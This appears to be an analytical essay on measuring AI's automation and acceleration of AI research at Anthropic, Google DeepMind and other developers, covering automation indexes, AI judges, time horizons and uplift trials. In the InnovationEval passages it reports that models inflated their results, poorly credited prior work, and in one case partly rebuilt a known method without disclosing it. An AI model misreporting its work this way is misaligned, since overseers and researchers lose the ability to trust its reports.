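Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects its list of tasks to have gaps. Even a complete list wouldn't measure how well AI does each task or show which tasks AI has to take over before progress speeds up dramatically. For example, AI systems may never need to write memos summarizing results if they can share what they know in other ways. They might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

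The number of tasks on the list also depends partly on who writes it. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, but someone else could split the same work more or less finely. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, its share is 25 percent. If someone splits five of those 15 into three tasks each, AI leads 25 of 70, or 36 percent, even though the research hasn't changed.

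### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, together with its compute figures. Epoch AI had rated what current AI does in general, but Anthropic took tasks from its own records and graded how its staff had actually done them:

1. For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20 percent of the staff in the relevant departments.
2. Claude drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents, including work records and Slack messages.
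3. Anthropic organized the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, which are types of work. According to IT之家, 378 of them are at the finest level.
4. It froze the nodes as a task basket, a fixed list that it can score repeatedly.
5. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
6. A separate Claude model, the judge, assigned automation levels.

In August, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. So at least 64 percent was at AL3, where AI collaborates on the work but people still direct it closely.

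The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent may reflect a fairly small change in how people work. If a quarter of the work moved from AL3 to AL4 and nothing else changed, the average level rose by only 0.25. Some of those tasks may already have been close to AL4 in February.

The border between the two levels is also hard to draw. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new training method, corrects its setup twice, and then decides which result to follow up. This could be classified as AL4, because the agent did most of the task from a high-level request and the researcher only corrected it, or as AL3, because the researcher made the important decision. Most of Anthropic's work is at one of these two levels, so the headline figure depends heavily on how the judge classifies such cases.

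Developers that use the index should publish the share of work at every level. A firm with 26 percent of its work at AL4 and the rest at AL3 is much more automated than one with 26 percent at AL4 and the rest at AL1, but both would have the same headline figure.

### Agreement between the judge and the staff

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with those of its staff. The judge and a staff member chose the same level 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members chose the same level only 35 percent of the time.

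The 35 percent figure suggests that the levels are hard to apply even within one company. Staff at two companies would presumably agree even less, so a comparison based on staff ratings would need clearer definitions or many raters per task.

The judge agreed with staff more often than staff agreed with each other. This can happen if the judge's ratings are near the middle of theirs. For example, if three people rate a task AL2, AL3 and AL4 and the judge rates it AL3, the judge agrees with one of them even though no two of them agree. It can also happen if people see the judge's rating before giving their own, so the comparison is only informative if they rated the tasks independently.

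Agreement within one level is a weak test when most of the work is at AL3 or AL4. Someone who rated every task AL3 without reading it would be within one level of the judge for more than 90 percent of Anthropic's work. They would match the judge exactly for at least 64 percent, compared with 59 percent for staff, though the tasks that staff rated may have had a different mix of levels from the whole index.

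The agreement rates also don't show whether the judge rates tasks too high. If the judge rates 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks AL4, and staff agree with 59 percent of its ratings, they disagree on 41 tasks. If the judge rated all 41 AL3 and staff rated them AL4, the staff's headline figure would be 67 percent. If staff rated all 26 of the judge's AL4 tasks lower and moved no others up to AL4, their figure would be zero. The real disagreements probably go both ways, and a table of the judge's ratings against the staff's would show how far they cancel out.

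A high correlation between a model's ratings and people's has the same limitation. When METR compared its model's time estimates with human ones, the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, and the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The correlation would have been just as high if the model had doubled every estimate, so it can't show whether a model's estimates are consistently too high or too low.

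A judge that rates tasks AL4 slightly too early can distort the trend as well as the level. The error is small while most tasks are far below AL4 but large once many are just below the border, so the judge would exaggerate the growth during that period.

### Applying the index at another developer

Anthropic published its methods partly so that other developers could use them, but it calls the measurements prototypes. As IT之家 reports, comparing developers still requires a common method and independent checks.

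A second developer could follow the same steps with its own documents, but it would end up with a different basket. It could instead score its work on Anthropic's 542 nodes, but those describe what Anthropic's staff did in July 2026, and some of the second developer's work might not fit. For instance, Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic's basket may have no suitable node for much of that work. Even Anthropic's basket might have been different if the company had sampled a month with more training runs or fewer product launches.

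Both developers could use Epoch AI's list as a shared layer. Each would sort its own detailed nodes into the list's sixty-odd tasks and publish the share of work at each level for every task. The detailed nodes could stay private, since they might reveal research plans. An outside party would have to check a sample of the sorting, because one firm might classify choosing the next experiment as planning and another as analysis.

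At both developers, the classification would also depend on what staff and agents write down. Agents usually leave a record of each step, but a researcher who changes a project's direction after a conversation at lunch may leave none. The index therefore probably misses some human judgment, and would miss more at a firm that makes decisions in meetings than at one that makes them on Slack.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic's judge is a Claude model grading how much Claude did. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google guidance that model judges may give higher scores to answers from related models and tend to favor longer answers. Deciding who led a task is different from scoring an answer, so the bias could be smaller here. But if every developer used its own model as the judge, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the firms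 or from their judges.

The evidence the judge reads may be unreliable too, if agents wrote some of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two AI models had to invent a new training technique. Both models reported inflated results, and their write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work their methods drew on. If agents exaggerate their part in a project in the same way, even an unbiased judge will rate the project too high.

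*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* says that outside verification would require a third party, or another company's model, to check the judge. One way to do this is to have two judges rate samples from both firms. In this invented example, each cell is the share of work that a judge places at AL4:

| | Firm A's work | Firm B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model as judge | 26% | 24% |
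| Firm B's model as judge | 20% | 18% |

If each firm used its own judge, A would report 26 percent and B 18 percent, a gap of eight points. If either judge were used for both firms, the gap would be two points. The other six points arise because A's judge gives higher percentages than B's for the same work.

Neither firm is likely to let a competitor's model read its internal documents over the internet. An outside assessor could instead run an open-weight model on each firm's own computers.

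### Same automation, different mix of work

Even with the same tasks and judge, firms can get different results because they do different amounts of each kind of work. Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. Suppose AI leads 50 percent of engineering and 5 percent of research judgment at two firms, but engineering makes up 70 percent of the work at firm A and 30 percent at firm B.

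| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering's share of the work | 70% | 30% |
| Research judgment's share of the work | 30% | 70% |
| AI-led share with the firm's own weights | 36.5% | 18.5% |
| AI-led share with common 50/50 weights | 27.5% | 27.5% |

A's figure is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 = 36.5 percent, and B's is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5 percent. A reader would conclude that A had automated about twice as much, although AI does the same share of each kind of work at both firms. The difference disappears when both figures are calculated with the same weights. Epidemiologists similarly compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations by applying each country's rate for each age group to one standard population.

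The figures that use each firm's own weights are still correct, and they are more useful for some purposes, such as finding out how much of A's research people still lead (63.5 percent). Common weights are better for finding out whether A uses AI more than B does for the same kind of work.

The choice of common weights can change the ranking if each firm is ahead in one kind of work. Suppose AI leads 60 percent of engineering and no research judgment at firm C, and 45 percent of engineering and 20 percent of research judgment at firm D. If engineering gets 70 percent of the weight and research judgment gets 30 percent, C scores 42 percent and D scores 37.5 percent. If those weights are reversed, C scores 18 percent and D scores 27.5 percent. C is ahead whenever engineering gets more than about 57 percent of the weight. Firms could avoid arguing about weights by publishing the AI-led share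 for each category, so that readers can apply their own.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, which could provide common weights. But people spend less time on a task once AI takes it over, so its weight falls. Suppose a team used to spend 50 hours a week on coding and 50 on planning. AI now leads all the coding, and people spend only ten hours supervising it. AI leads 50 percent of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only 17 percent (ten hours out of 60) if they are weighted by the current ones.

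Adding the agents' own hours would have the opposite effect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. If agents in the example spend 300 hours a week on the coding, AI leads 310 of the 360 hours, or 86 percent.

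A more stable weight would be the time a skilled person would need for each task without AI. It doesn't fall when AI takes over the task or rise when a firm runs slower agents. But someone has to estimate it, and the errors METR found in its model's time estimates would carry over into the weights.

### A basket that ages

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they measure inflation. They track the price of a fixed basket of goods so that a change in what people buy doesn't look like a change in prices. But people buy less of whatever has become expensive and start buying new products, so a basket from 1995, which would contain camera film and no smartphones, no longer matches what they buy.

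Anthropic's frozen basket has the same advantage, because the index can't rise just because staff do more of the work that AI is good at. It will also become outdated, probably much faster than a basket of groceries. A reader of Redwood Research's post on Mythos Preview objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what work a company does. AI is already changing the work at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that staff were turning to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. Its share rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. The July basket presumably includes some meta-work, but too little if the share keeps rising.

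An outdated basket can make automation look either higher or lower than it is. Suppose that by July 2027 AI leads 70 percent of the work in the 2026 basket, but the basket covers only 60 percent of the firm's current work. If the other 40 percent is mostly directing and checking agents, and AI leads 10 percent of it, then AI leads 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46 percent of all current work. If the new work is instead mostly extra experiments that agents run on their own, and AI leads 90 percent of it, the share is 78 percent.

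Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Even if the index follows that path, it would show only that AI had taken over nearly all the kinds of work that staff did in July 2026. People could still be leading a lot of work that didn't exist then.

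The February figure has the reverse problem if Anthropic scored it on the same basket of tasks. Some of July's tasks may have existed only because AI had made them possible, and staff may have stopped doing some of February's tasks by then.

Statistical offices deal with outdated baskets by replacing them regularly and linking the old series to the new one, which they call chaining. A developer could do the same by scoring both baskets in the month when it switches. Continuing the example in which people spend more time directing agents:

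| | July 2026 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 basket | 26% | 70% | |
| 2027 basket | | 46% | 60% |

On an unchanged list of tasks, automation rose by 44 points in the first year. The score on each year's newest basket rose by only 20 points, from 26 to 46 percent. The 24-point difference comes from the change in the work. The chained series would show the 44-point rise, followed by a rise of 14 points in the second year.

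However, the chained total isn't a share of any real work. Adding both rises to the original 26 percent gives 84 percent, while AI leads only 60 percent of the work in the newest basket. After a few more links, the total could exceed 100 percent. Developers should therefore publish the chained series to show the pace of automation and the newest basket to show its level.

Firms would also have to replace their baskets at the same time. In July 2027, two identical firms could report 70 and 46 percent just because one still used its 2026 basket. The same goes for judges. When a firm switches to a newer model as its judge, it should have the old and new judges grade the same month, to show how much of any change in the results comes from the judge.

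## Could shared test tasks put developers' claims on one scale?

When developers classify their own research, each classifies different work. An outside organization could avoid this by setting everyone the same tasks. It could give the tasks to the developers' models, as most existing tests do, to learn which model is best at research. Or it could give them to the developers' staff, who would do some with their AI tools and some without, to learn how much those tools speed up the staff at each developer.

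### METR's time horizons

The best-known shared measure of models is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times and finds where it crosses 50 percent. Because all models are tested on the same tasks and measured against the same human times, different developers' models are on one scale.

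METR published new results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

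The models did worse at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where software can check the answers, as in coding and math. Designing evaluations and scoring arguments are closer to choosing a research direction than most coding tasks are. But a task can't help rank developers if every model fails it or every model solves it.

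Time horizons have also become harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A competitor's model with an estimated horizon of 30 hours would have been well inside that range. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Longer tasks help, but someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

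Errors in human completion times matter less for ranking developers than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But these errors shift the horizons of different developers' models in the same direction, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

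Equal growth in two models' horizons may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer whose models were still in the easy range would seem to be catching up faster than it was.

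### Tests closer to AI research

METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on AI research and development. Wijk, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *RE-Bench* because few such tests existed, and none were both highly realistic and directly comparable to human performance. Google has an internal version with 74 machine learning engineering tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed about half of its runs, compared with 27 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones, so model size may explain some of the difference, rather than progress between generations. Other developers' RE-Bench scores are comparable with Google's only if those developers use the same version.

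Other companies' internal tests differ even more. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's test has agents optimize a model on ordinary processors. OpenAI's uses nanoGPT, a small language model that researchers compete to train as fast as possible, and gives the agent one H100 chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect asked 18 models from different developers to improve nanoGPT's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model as it learns. It did 153 runs of up to eight days, each on eight H200 chips. Using the same chips for every model removes the differences in hardware, but a single task covers only a small part of research.

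Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a broader test in which five models attempted 25 machine learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the test in which both models inflated their results, covers a whole research project. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which an AI teaches itself from its mistakes. Owen and Bye explain that neither model had seen the recent paper by human researchers that describes the method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

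Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded gains due to chance in repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Epoch AI also tested newer models, whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the paper's results, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

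InnovationEval is better evidence about what AI can't yet do than about which developer is ahead. The test has only one technique to discover, so a single good idea could reverse the ranking. A developer whose training data ends a few months later also has an advantage unrelated to how inventive its model is.

### From a model's score to its developer's acceleration

Gemini 4 Argon's success rate on Google's RE-Bench was nearly double that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Google found no significant acceleration of its research. These findings are compatible because a test score measures what a model can do on certain tasks, while acceleration also depends on how staff use the model.

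Real work is often harder for AI than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those of AI in actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For example, if a benchmark suggested that a model could handle 33-hour tasks at that success rate, OpenAI's agents would reach the same rate only on tasks of about one hour.

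Part of that gap may come from different ways of estimating human time. METR's testers know less about a task than a professional doing similar work would, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it. Automatic tests may accept code that a colleague would send back for changes.

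Even on identical work, two firms can gain different amounts from equally good models. Suppose each firm's model completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. Explaining a task to the AI takes an hour at both firms, but checking the result takes two hours at firm A and only half an hour at firm B, which has better automatic tests. If the check shows that the AI failed, the researcher then does the task by hand. The average task takes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 13 = 8 hours at A and 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 11.5 = 6.5 hours at B, so the speedup is 1.25 at A and 1.54 at B.

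Staff can also learn which tasks to give to a model. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers who could recognize the tasks it always solves would waste much less time than those who handed over tasks at random.

A score also measures a particular model, and the developer's staff may be using a different one, either a competitor's or a newer one of their own that public tests don't cover yet.

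### Giving each firm's staff the same tasks

Researchers have already proposed or tried parts of a shared test of uplift. Chan and colleagues include randomized comparisons of human and AI performance among their metrics, partly so that a company can see whether AI speeds up its safety research less than its capabilities research. They note that this takes significantly more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script comes closer, because everyone did the same task under the same time limit, but it compared two models from one developer. An outside organization could extend the design to several developers:

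1. Tasks: the organization writes 30 tasks that take a researcher about eight hours without AI. Ten are coding, ten are running experiments, and ten are planning and analysis. It keeps them secret and doesn't use any developer's own code.
2. Staff: it randomly picks 60 people from each firm's research staff, using the same definition of research staff and the same proportions of junior and senior people.
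3. Assignment: each person does two tasks of the same kind on separate days, one with AI and one without. The organization randomly decides which task they do with AI and which they do first.
4. Tools: with AI, people can use everything their firm normally gives them, including unreleased models. They get the same number of chips for experiments on both days and at every firm.
5. Scoring: people work for eight hours, and the organization saves a copy of their work every half hour. Software scores the code. Outside experts score the plans and analyses without knowing the firm or whether the person used AI. If people with AI achieve in two hours what people without it achieve in eight, the speedup is 4.
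6. Conversion: the organization combines the speedups for the three kinds of work according to how much of each kind the firm does.

The last step is necessary because the tasks are the same everywhere but the firms' research isn't. Suppose the results are as follows, with the shares of time showing how long each kind of work would take without AI:

| Kind of work | Speedup at A | Share of time at A | Speedup at B | Share of time at B |
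|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 30% |
| Running experiments | 2.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Planning and analysis | 1.2 | 30% | 1.5 | 50% |

Work that used to take A's staff 100 hours now takes 50/4 + 20/2 + 30/1.2 = 47.5 hours, a speedup of 2.1. Work that used to take B's staff 100 hours now takes 30/3 + 20/2 + 50/1.5 = 53.3 hours, a speedup of 1.9. But if both firms spent 40 percent of their time on coding, 20 percent on running experiments and 40 percent on planning and analysis, A's speedup would be 1.9 and B's would be 2.0. A has the larger speedup on the firms' actual work because it does more coding, where AI helps most.

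This calculation assumes that staff keep doing the same mix of work. If they do more of the work that AI speeds up most, a version of Kwa's formula is more appropriate. It gives 4^0.5 × 2^0.2 × 1.2^0.3 = 2.4 for A's own mix and 2.0 for B's. On the common mix, it puts A slightly ahead, by 2.15 to 2.10. The organization should therefore choose the formula before it sees the results, and publish the speedup for each kind of work so that readers can try another formula.

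### Objections to the protocol

Researchers usually work on code they know well, and AI may help them less there than on unfamiliar code. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's 2025 trial had years of experience with their projects. Because the shared tasks would use unfamiliar code, the protocol would probably overstate the speedup at every firm. If it did so by about the same factor everywhere, the ranking would still be right. The organization could reduce the error by basing the tasks on one open-source codebase and giving participants a few days to learn it. A firm that has connected its AI tools to its own code and documents would still be at a disadvantage, because those connections wouldn't help with outside tasks. To estimate how much this matters, some participants could do a third and fourth task from their own team's plans, again one with AI and one without.

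Eight hours is also very short for research. Longer projects probably involve more of the judgment that METR found models lacking, which is another reason the measured speedup could be too high. The organization could take a finished research project, give participants its records up to an important decision, and ask them what to do next. Experts who know how the project turned out would grade the answers. Some participants could also do tasks that last a week. None of this would show whether AI helps people choose better projects, so the organization should report the result as a speedup on tasks of a certain length rather than as researcher uplift.

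Many researchers no longer want to work without AI, which was the main problem in METR's second trial. Assigning the tasks prevents people from holding back the ones AI helps with most, but they can still refuse to take part. Those who do take part may be out of practice. Suppose a task took someone eight hours without AI in 2024 and takes four with AI today. If they now need ten hours without AI because they rarely write code by hand, the measured speedup is 2.5 instead of 2. As in the earlier design for two developers, the organization could instead compare current AI with the same older open-weight model at every firm.

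One eight-hour task may not fill the day for researchers who run several agents at once, so the organization could instead hand out a set of tasks for the day and score everything people finish.

The tasks could also leak, as the newer models' results in InnovationEval illustrate. The risk is greater here because each developer's own model is given the tasks, and the developer may keep a record of them. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it requires the companies hosting the models to retain no data. A developer could promise the same, but it would be safer to test all developers in the same week and never use the tasks again. The next year's tasks might then be easier or harder. The organization could test one unchanged open-weight model on both sets and use the difference in its scores to make a rough correction.

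Finally, the test would be expensive. If 60 people each work for 16 hours, a firm gives up 960 hours of staff time, which costs $144,000 at METR's old rate of $150 an hour and more at frontier developers' salaries. Chips, expert graders and writing the tasks would add to the cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests become more expensive to create as AI improves. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024.

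Sixty people at each firm may also be too few. If individual speedups typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2.2, two firms' results would have to differ by about a third before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 200 people at each firm, a difference of about 17 percent would be enough, but the staff time would cost $480,000 per firm at the same hourly rate. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on chips can afford this once a year.

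Developers may worry more about secrecy than about money. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. A speedup on tasks written by an outsider would reveal much less about how a firm does its research than a speedup on the firm's own tasks. Outside access to unreleased models also has a precedent, since METR's joint pilot with four developers used their most capable internal models.

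## Did Anthropic speed up while Google DeepMind did not?

In October 2026, Google reported that AI had not significantly accelerated research at DeepMind. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These findings contrast more sharply than any others published about two frontier developers. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that DeepMind didn't. Even if both findings are correct, AI could be helping the two companies' researchers equally.

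### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

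The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index puts models on one scale even if they have taken different benchmarks, by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

probability that model i answers question j correctly = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

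Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

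The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that help, progress would be 1.18 times as fast, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of 1.9/1.18 = 1.6. AI's full acceleration of research would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little during the baseline period.

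Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and thinks METR is implying that the full evidence is stronger than the public evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### Google's finding and Kavukcuoglu's statement

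Google uses a General Capability Index, built from the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks. The index has risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed the difference to more compute and organizational investment.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Index | AECI | General Capability Index |
| Result | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Steady, about 0.1 points a month |
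| Compared with | March 2024 to October 2025 | The index's own trend |
| Main cause of above-trend progress | AI | Compute and organization |
| Who did the analysis | METR, subject to redactions | Google |

Kavukcuoglu said in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities. That can be consistent with DeepMind's steady pace on the index, because he was talking about how much AI contributes, while the index measures whether progress is faster than it used to be. If good ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind's progress might have slowed from 0.1 points a month to 0.07 without AI. AI would then be speeding it up by more than 40 percent, and the index would still show a straight line.

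DeepMind may also have sped up too recently for the index to show it. If its pace had doubled at the start of July, its best model at the end of September would have been only 0.3 points above the old trend. A larger training run could easily explain a gap that small. For Anthropic, METR had about a year of results from after the change in pace.

Argon could therefore be a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, and we can't tell which from a single model. The next few Gemini models should make this clearer. If they stay above the old trend line by the same amount, Argon was a one-time jump, and if they rise further above it, DeepMind has sped up.

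### Two indexes with different benchmarks

AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, while Google's index rises by 1.2. These numbers don't show that Anthropic is faster, because the size of a point is arbitrary on both scales. Dividing each index's new pace by its old pace removes the units, but the result still depends on how each scale spaces weak and strong models. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 120 on one index and 100, 110 and 130 on another. Both indexes rank the models the same way, but the yearly gain stays at 10 points on the first and doubles from 10 to 20 on the second.

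Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the benchmark. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checking how well each predicted the later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the index of mathematics, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks developers' recent training may not have focused on such conditions. Epoch AI could also have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

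Google's 92 benchmarks could similarly include more tasks on which progress has been slow at every developer. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, and the three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study mostly cover programming and mathematics. Anthropic could have doubled its pace on such tasks while improving at its old pace on others.

An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives a different impression of Google than Google's own does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53, up from 30 for Google's last model outside the smaller Flash class, more than seven months earlier. Part of the jump comes from the long gap between the two models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, so a chart that includes Flash models would show a smaller jump. The gains came mainly from fewer hallucinations and stronger performance as an agent, which another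 index might weight less.

Scoring both firms' models on both indexes would be the most direct way to find out how much of the contrast comes from the indexes. If Anthropic's models also sped up on Google's index, and Google's models didn't speed up on AECI, the indexes couldn't explain the difference. AECI already includes OpenAI's released models, but Anthropic tests those in their public configurations and Claude in its best internal one. Google's scores would be comparable to Claude's only if Google's models were also tested in their best internal configurations.

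### Reasoning models and the baseline

AI progress had already sped up shortly after METR's baseline period began. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Suppose a developer improved by 8 points a year until April 2024 and has improved by 15 points a year since. Its pace has nearly doubled compared with 2022 to early 2024, but it hasn't sped up at all compared with METR's baseline. A developer that adopted the new methods early can therefore look steady, while one that adopted them late seems to accelerate.

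Large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the public ECI scores by developer in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic's change is visible without AECI or unreleased models. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's isn't also the result of large-scale reinforcement learning.

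METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But reinforcement learning can't easily explain why the ability of Anthropic's models to predict text before any reinforcement learning also improved faster in 2026. METR also had access to separate internal data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist didn't have.

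Epoch AI's public scores also allow a rough estimate of DeepMind's pace during most of METR's baseline period. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.7 in September 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. That is about 18 points a year, or 15 to 26 given the uncertainty in the two scores. Anthropic's old pace on AECI was about 15 points a year (29 divided by 1.9). The indexes aren't identical, but DeepMind may well have been improving at least as fast as Anthropic before Anthropic sped up. So even if Anthropic accelerated and DeepMind didn't, we can't tell from that alone which is now moving faster.

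### Released and unreleased models

METR's analysis includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz thinks that if it covered only public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a larger kind of model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

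dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. METR's figure would then combine a one-time gain with a smaller lasting acceleration. The distinction matters for forecasts, because a jump from making models larger doesn't repeat unless the developer makes them larger again.

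Internal models can also make progress look faster than it is if an analyst adds them to the end of a series of released ones. Suppose a firm's models improve by two points a month, and it always releases a model three months after finishing it. Its released models lie on a straight line when plotted by release date. But a model it has just finished is six points above that line, although the pace hasn't changed. Dating every model by when the firm finished it avoids this problem.

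In December, Anthropic published AECI scores for three unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). The models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4, below the internal model from September.

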